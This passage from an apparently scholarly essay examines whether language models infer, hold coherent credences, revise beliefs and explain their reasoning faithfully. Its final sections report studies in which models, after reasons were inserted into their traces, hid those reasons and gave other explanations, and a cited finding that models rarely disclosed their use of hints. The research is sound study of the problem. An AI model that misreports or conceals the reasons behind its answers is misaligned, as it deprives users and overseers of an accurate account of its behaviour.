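This is strong evidence that transformers can bind variables. Millière and Buckner call the method a clear case of a step that doesn't depend on content. They leave open whether it is a bare inferential transition, because the network's representations may lack the sentence-like structure that such a transition requires. The network also kept its early shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, it still mostly copied the number from there, and it used the general method when the shortcut would have failed.

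The model learned only from these programs, so one trained on ordinary text might not develop anything similar. But Wu and colleagues report that in 2024 Feng and Steinhardt found a related mechanism in every sufficiently large language model they studied from two families. The mechanism marks which attributes belong to which things. A chatbot could use such marks to link 12:30 to the train and 12:45 to the meeting.

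Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for logical steps in GPT-2 Medium, an early and fairly small language model. They gave it incomplete syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and counted its answer as correct if

P(C | text) > P(B | text)

They found that early parts of the network steer the model towards B, because the model tends to repeat the premise "All A are B". Other parts detect that B has occurred twice and suppress it, while later parts carry C to the end of the sentence. Parts that perform a task together form a circuit. Disabling this circuit made the model worse at the task, but when only the other parts of the same type were disabled, the model performed as well as it had with every part working.

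Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit works by correcting an error, not by applying the rules a logician would use. They tested the model on 15 valid forms of syllogism, and it was right at least 60% of the time on only four of them and 4% of the time on the worst. The circuit may not even respond to what "all" means. If the second premise above were "Some B are C", it would no longer follow that all A are C. But B would still occur twice, so a circuit that suppresses repeated terms would presumably still favour C.

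The circuit also depends less on content than a general habit of completing sentences would, but the model's knowledge of the world still affects it. With true premises about men, humans and mortals, the circuit alone was still enough to do the task. With false premises, such as that all pilots are people and all people are blond, the model still needed the circuit, but the circuit alone was no longer enough. Kim and colleagues concluded that knowledge from pretraining interferes with the circuit through other parts of the network. Some newer small models do much better. Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly completed all the syllogisms that used letters, 99% of those with true premises and 90% of those with false ones.

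People's beliefs interfere with their reasoning too. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports that both people and models tend to judge a syllogism valid if its conclusion is believable and invalid if it isn't. Believability had little effect on either for simpler problems. Millière and Buckner add that models are less confident about the problems that take people longer. So if interference from beliefs showed that language models make no inferences, it would show the same about people.

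Other researchers have tried to reduce the interference by adjusting a model's activity, its prompts or its training, or by moving the logical step outside the network. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that translates each sentence into a logical formula and uses Prover9, a conventional program, to check whether the conclusion follows. The fact that most pilots aren't blond doesn't affect Prover9's result. But nobody thinks Prover9 believes anything about pilots, so following rules that ignore content isn't enough for inference. The steps also have to connect thoughts, as all three accounts require.

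Even if a circuit inside a model makes inferences, the model might not. Gottlieb and colleagues point out that our visual systems have to infer what is in front of us from incomplete information, but we don't say that we make inferences whenever we see. One difference is that we can't change what our visual systems do by learning something new. A stick half under water still looks bent after we find out that it is straight. But the traveller stops thinking she will be late as soon as she hears about the new time, and she plans the rest of her day accordingly. If this is what makes an inference hers, a chatbot's comparison of the two times could be its own inference too, provided that new information can overturn the result and the chatbot uses that result in its other answers.

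## Tests of coherence, belief revision and stated reasons

A system that draws conclusions for reasons may still have beliefs that don't fit together. Suppose a chatbot is 80% confident that the traveller will be on time for her meeting and 50% confident that she won't be. The two figures should add up to 100%, so at least one must be wrong. Philosophers call this rule a coherence norm because it concerns how beliefs fit with one another, not how well they match the facts.

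A system can conform to a norm without being subject to it. The chances that a tossed coin lands heads or tails always add up to 1, but the coin isn't subject to a norm that they should. A person who is 70% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't is subject to the norm even though she breaks it. She follows the norm only if it guides her, for instance if she notices the conflict and changes her mind because of it. Experiments on language models mostly measure whether their outputs conform to a norm, which leaves open whether the norm applies to the models and whether they follow it.

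### Whether a model has to be coherent

Hofweber and colleagues argue that coherence norms apply to some language models but not others. A base model is supposed to match its training text, and the people who wrote that text contradict one another, so a model that reproduces their contradictions is working as intended. Humans learn from the world, which contains no contradictions even when our evidence about it conflicts. But if post-training gives a model's inner states the aim of being true, contradictory beliefs defeat that aim, because they can't all be true.

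For degrees of belief, they rely on an argument that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. It measures inaccuracy by the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between credences and the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0. If the traveller turns out to be on time, the chatbot's credences of 0.8 and 0.5 score

(1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.29

and if she doesn't, they score 0.89. Credences of 0.65 and 0.35, which add up to 1, would score 0.245 and 0.845. They are more accurate whatever happens to the train. Joyce proved that credences that break the laws of probability always have a rival like this, so anything that aims at accuracy has a reason to avoid them.

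The argument is convincing if the model aims at the truth. But if post-training has taught it to aim at approval, coherence may be of little use to it. It might win the approval of two users who disagree about politics by giving them contradictory answers.

It is also hard to tell why a particular model contradicts itself. It may be failing to meet a norm of rationality, or it may have faithfully learned contradictions in its training text. Hofweber and colleagues propose to separate these explanations by training models on text whose consistency researchers control. Betz and Richardson describe such an experiment in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023). They trained small models on an artificial language that can only express the order of 200 objects. Although the training texts were consistent, the models' credences were not.

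Voting theory suggests one possible reason why a model trained on consistent texts might still be incoherent. Suppose one text ranks three options in the order A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each text is consistent, but two of the three put A before B, two put B before C and two put C before A, so a model that sides with the majority on each pair will have inconsistent preferences. Betz and Richardson's models became more coherent when they trained further on text they had generated themselves. Nobody had rewarded them for telling the truth, so on Hofweber and colleagues' view they may have come to conform to a norm of coherence that didn't apply to them.

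### Reading confidence off the next token

To test whether credences are coherent, we first have to measure them. A language model's probabilities are about which token comes next, not about whether a train will be on time. Hofweber and colleagues connect the two by imagining that someone asks the model "Is it the case that *p*?" They add up the probabilities of every way of assenting, such as "yes" and "sure", to get as(*p*), and of every way of dissenting to get ds(*p*). The model's credence in *p* is then

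cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*))

If the forms of "yes" have a total probability of 0.60 and the forms of "no" have 0.15, the credence is 0.60/0.75, or 0.8. The formula leaves out the other 0.25, which belongs to replies that are neither "yes" nor "no", such as a refusal to answer.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, reject the same formula. Some of the missing 0.25 may belong to "probably" or "perhaps". These words express an attitude to the proposition just as "yes" does, so it seems arbitrary to leave them out. But there is no obvious way to combine a 60% chance of "yes" with a 20% chance of "probably" into one number. Models also give different probabilities for different wordings of the same question, and there is no reason to treat any one wording as the right one.

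Hofweber and colleagues exclude replies like "I am quite sure" so that they can check whether what a model says about its confidence matches its credence. They couldn't check this if the credence already depended on what the model said. That is a fair reason, but it does little to solve the problem with excluding "probably". A sensible speaker who is 70% confident may say "probably" nearly every time, and the formula would then measure her confidence from the few occasions when she said something else.

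Researchers also commonly ask a model for a percentage, but the model picks its reply partly at random, so it might have given a different one. Or they ask the same question a hundred times and count the answers, but the count depends on the temperature setting. A model that answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time at a temperature of 1 would answer "yes" about 94% of the time at 0.5 and 67% of the time at 2. Keeling and Street suggest keeping the temperature used in training, which is usually 1, and sampling from all tokens in proportion to their probability.

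This removes the distortion but doesn't explain why the frequency of an answer should match the model's confidence in it. A person who is 80% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia doesn't say "Sydney" every fifth time we ask. Hofweber and colleagues think it natural that a more confident model would be more likely to say "yes", and it may be, but their formula requires the probability of "yes" to equal the model's confidence. Keeling and Street conclude that language models may well have credences, but that the usual techniques could still fail to detect what they are.

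### What a belief inside the network would have to do

An economist can find out what people believe by offering them bets. This doesn't work with a language model, which can't collect its winnings and may not want them. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking inside the network for a state that marks sentences as true or false. They list four conditions that such a state should meet to a reasonable degree before we call it a belief:

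- Accuracy: it is mostly right about subjects on which we would expect the model to be right.
- Coherence: it respects logic and doesn't change when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it when producing text.

Herrmann and Levinstein had already shown that accuracy alone isn't enough to establish that a probe has found what a model believes. Other researchers had trained probes that told true sentences from false ones more than 80% of the time, but none of the sentences included negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but wasn't truth. Coherence alone isn't enough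 either, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could be largely coherent without recording what the model believes.

Use is harder to test. In one of their examples, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper. Researchers could change the state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true. If the model then recommended the newspaper, that would be evidence that it had relied on the state.

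Uniformity is a different kind of condition, as Herrmann and Levinstein partly accept when they call it pragmatic. If a network recorded truths about cities in one way and truths about numbers in another, its beliefs would be harder for us to read, but that is no reason to think it had none. Some evidence suggests that models do record truths in different ways, since the direction in a network's activity that separates true from false can differ even between "is" and "is not" sentences about cities.

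### Updating on evidence

Bayes's rule also says how credences should change. Suppose we are comparing two hypotheses, c₁ and c₂, and learn some evidence x. Then

log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)] = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

The left side is how much the odds between the hypotheses change. The right side is how much better one of them predicts the evidence than the other.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) measured both sides of the theorem separately. In one example, the hypotheses are that a speaker's favourite author is Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is the speaker's remark that they prefer reading social observers. The researchers measured how much the remark shifted the model's probabilities for the two names, and what probability the model gave the remark after each name. They repeated this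 for 6,460 combinations in ten categories, using models from five families.

Larger models followed Bayes's rule more closely. The correlation between the two sides of the rule was 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 140 million parameters and 0.74 for a Qwen model with nearly 15 billion. Across all the models, agreement with the rule correlated strongly with the logarithm of size (r = 0.906). But every model changed its odds too little. Even the large Qwen model changed them only about half as much as the rule required, and in the right direction 76% of the time.

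These were all base models, to which Hofweber and colleagues say coherence norms don't generally apply. A better match with Bayes's rule therefore doesn't mean that a model is obeying it more faithfully. Even a perfect predictor of text might not match it, because the two sides of the rule come from texts that put the name and the remark in opposite orders, and people may write differently depending on which comes first.

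Hofweber and colleagues can't make sense of what would count as evidence for a model, so they also deny that norms about changing one's beliefs apply to present models after post-training. This seems right when an engineer edits a model's weights, which changes its beliefs from outside without giving it a reason. But they say that people get evidence from communication as well as perception, and the traveller's message about her meeting is communication. If a running instance of the model can have beliefs, it is hard to see why her message couldn't be evidence for it.

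### Changing no more than necessary

Bayes's rule is about degrees of belief. For beliefs that one simply holds or doesn't, the most influential theory of revision is AGM, named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, their 1985 paper still forms the core of the field. The theory represents beliefs as sentences and lays down postulates for changing them. Its central idea is that we should change our beliefs as little as we can.

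When the traveller's meeting moves to 12:45, the Success postulate requires the chatbot to accept the new time. Consistency requires it to stop believing that the meeting is at 12:15. Inclusion forbids it from adding anything that doesn't follow, such as that her train has been rescheduled too. Preservation requires it to keep beliefs that the news doesn't affect, such as that she arrives at 12:30.

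*AGM-Bench* turned these and other postulates into 2,400 artificial scenarios and tested seven language models. All of them usually satisfied Success and Consistency but systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation. They did worse when they had to revise repeatedly, keeping retracted information and dropping beliefs that the new information didn't affect. Two early-2025 models with extra training in reasoning, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better at a single revision but got worse faster than ordinary chat models as revisions continued. In 2024 *Belief Revision* had found that about 30 models generally struggled to revise their conclusions at all, so the newest models may well do better again.

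A high score for Success is limited evidence of rationality. A chatbot that gave in to every correction, as Gemini did when Piwek challenged its multiplication, would satisfy Success perfectly, but a rational person sometimes replies that the new information must be wrong. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) lists this assumption of complete deference to new information among the criticisms of AGM. Another criticism is that the original theory has too few rules for repeated revision, which is why *AGM-Bench* added postulates from elsewhere for those tests. Still, we don't need to accept any particular theory to see that a chatbot is making a mistake if it keeps using a meeting time that the traveller has withdrawn.

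### Whether decisions fit the stated probabilities

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether language models making medical diagnoses act as if they believe the probabilities they state. They gave GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning effort), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout four tasks, on structural heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. In one conversation, the model gave the probability that a patient had the condition. In a separate conversation with the same information, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

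Whatever a near-rational agent's goals, its stated probability should reflect all the information about the patient's condition that affects its decision. The researchers didn't assume that the models shared a doctor's priorities, or even that they always chose the best option by their own standards. Suppose a model gives every patient in two groups a 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses it in only one group. If the disease is more common in that group, the model's decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out.

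This happened to some extent in all 16 combinations of task and model. To measure it, the researchers predicted who was ill from the stated probabilities, then added the models' decisions to see how much the predictions improved. The error fell by about 15% on average for Llama, but only by 5% or 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Some of this may be due to rounding, since a model may say "30%" for both 27% and 33% but still distinguish them when it decides.

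A rational agent should also become more likely to treat a condition as present when its probability rises. The models clearly did so in nine of the combinations, the results were compatible with it in six, and the choices moved in the wrong direction in one, Llama on fever. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) similarly found that models decided which work contracts to attempt roughly as someone would who believed the models' stated chances of success.

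Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models' probabilities were consistent with one another. A patient's overall chance of illness should equal the average of the chances in each subgroup, weighted by how likely the patient is to belong to that subgroup. The models often broke this rule, including those whose decisions fitted their probabilities well. So a system may act on incoherent credences, as people often do.

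Passing such tests shows only that a rational agent who sincerely held the stated probabilities could have behaved the same way. Yamin and colleagues compare passing to failing to disprove the model's report, and point out that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver would also pass. An interpretationist might say that belief requires nothing more. Keeling and Street would want more, because they think that when researchers attribute credences, they mean inner states that cause behaviour.

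### Altered puzzles and unfamiliar games

Coherence also requires giving the same answer to problems that differ only in ways that don't matter. Earlier language models often failed at this. Millière and Buckner describe models that could solve advanced mathematical problems but failed variations of the riddle about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. If someone changes the metal to two kilograms, a model that has learned the riddle may still say the metal and feathers weigh the same. Most of the studies they cite date from 2023 and 2024.

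People are also sensitive to things that shouldn't matter. In the four-card puzzle, many more people choose correctly when the rule is about who may drink alcohol than when it is about vowels and odd numbers, although the logic is the same. Millière and Buckner discuss studies in which models also did better with familiar content. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that models did better in concrete scenarios than in abstract ones.

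ARC-AGI-3, a test made by the ARC Prize Foundation, is meant to pose unfamiliar problems. It puts a player into new game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all the environments, and the leading language models scored under 1%. Those scores fitted the view that language models could handle only problems close to their training examples, but they are evidence only about the models of that time.

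An altered riddle is hard because the solver has to resist a familiar answer. A new game has no such answer, so it doesn't test quite the same thing. A system might therefore be excellent at discovering rules and still answer too quickly when a question resembles one it has seen many times. To find out whether current models do this, we would need to test them on new alterations of well-known problems.

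### When the reason given is not the reason that operated

A system's right answers don't show why it gave them, and its own explanation may not show this either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. Almost all of them denied that position had affected them. Psychologists call a sincere but false explanation like this confabulation.

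Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, produced something similar in language models. They asked three models for lists in which one item almost always appeared, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They then inserted a reason for leaving that item out into the model's reasoning trace, and the model continued as if it had written the reason itself. The reason was either extreme, such as hatred of humans, or plausible, such as that propagandists had misused Einstein's name. Afterwards, they asked the model why the item was missing. The table gives the results as percentages of replies.

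| Model | Still listed the item: extreme reason | Still listed the item: plausible reason | Admitted the extreme reason | Admitted the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26 | 44 | 5 | 35 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8 | 7 | 18 | 71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 14 | 1 | 14 |

Without an inserted reason, all three models listed the item more than 99% of the time, so the content of a trace can change the answer. But when asked why the item was missing, the models mostly gave other explanations, such as wanting to represent different fields of science. The rates of admission may be somewhat too low, because the researchers seem to have asked this question even when the model had listed the item.

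Related experiments put a hint in the question instead. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models revealed their use of hints in only 1% to 20% of cases.

A closer human comparison is a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues. People chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenters secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. This is poor evidence that people never act for reasons, and a model's inaccurate explanations are equally poor evidence that the model never does.

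Unlike the shoppers, who had no record of what had influenced them, at least some of the models could apparently read the inserted reason when they answered, since one reply admitted that the model's private thinking contained an unprofessional instruction. If a model could read the reason, leaving it out is more like concealment than confabulation. Hao and colleagues also found that patterns of activity associated with deception and flattery became stronger when the models gave false explanations. But post-training rewards models for sounding reasonable, so a model might also leave out a hateful reason because it has learned not to write such things.

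### Right answers after wrong steps

Inserting a reason shows that a trace *can* affect an answer, but it doesn't show that the steps a model normally writes lead to its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared the point at which a model's inner activity settles on an answer with the point at which its trace reaches one. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, the two points often differed, most often because the trace continued after the model had settled. Similarly, a traveller who has already decided to take the earlier train may go on listing its advantages. The advantages she lists after deciding aren't her reasons for the decision, although those she listed before may have been.

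Some traces contain steps that couldn't justify the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) used school-style arithmetic problems in which a program can check every step. Only 0.5% of correct answers followed an invalid trace on problems of depth 15, but this rose to 7.5% at depth 20 and 31.6% at depth 23. A right answer is therefore worse evidence of good reasoning on the hardest problems.

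More surprisingly, models can learn from reasoning traces that are wrong or irrelevant. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam (2025) trained some networks from scratch on problems with correct solution steps, and others on problems with steps that had nothing to do with them. The second group did about as well as the first, and better on problems unlike those in training. *Position* (2025) reports that models given further training on incorrect steps with correct answers did better than models trained on correct steps.

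If meaningless steps help as much as meaningful ones, the meaning of the steps can't be what helps. Each extra token may help by giving the network another round of processing, regardless of what the token means. But in these experiments, researchers chose the traces used for training. A model that has learned to write its own traces may still use their content. When a trace lets a model solve a problem too long for a single pass, something in the trace has probably carried the intermediate results.

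Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on a stated reasoning step by changing that step. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) advises that a reasoning trace is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer if changing the trace usually doesn't change the answer. A change that only makes the answer worse is not very informative either, because any damage might do that. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) therefore describes interventions that should lead to one particular new answer. Suppose a chatbot writes that the train arrives at 12:30 and concludes that the traveller will be on time for her 12:45 meeting. Researchers could replace the model's internal activity for 12:30 with its activity for 13:00. If the chatbot then says that she will be 15 minutes late, the step carried the arrival time and the conclusion depended on it.

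A similar experiment could test whether a chatbot follows a coherence norm. Researchers could make one of its states record the meeting time as 12:45 and another as 12:15, without changing the traveller's message. A system that merely tends to produce consistent text might use one time when she asks about a taxi and the other when she asks about coffee. A system that follows the norm would detect the conflict and, because of it, check her message and correct the wrong state.
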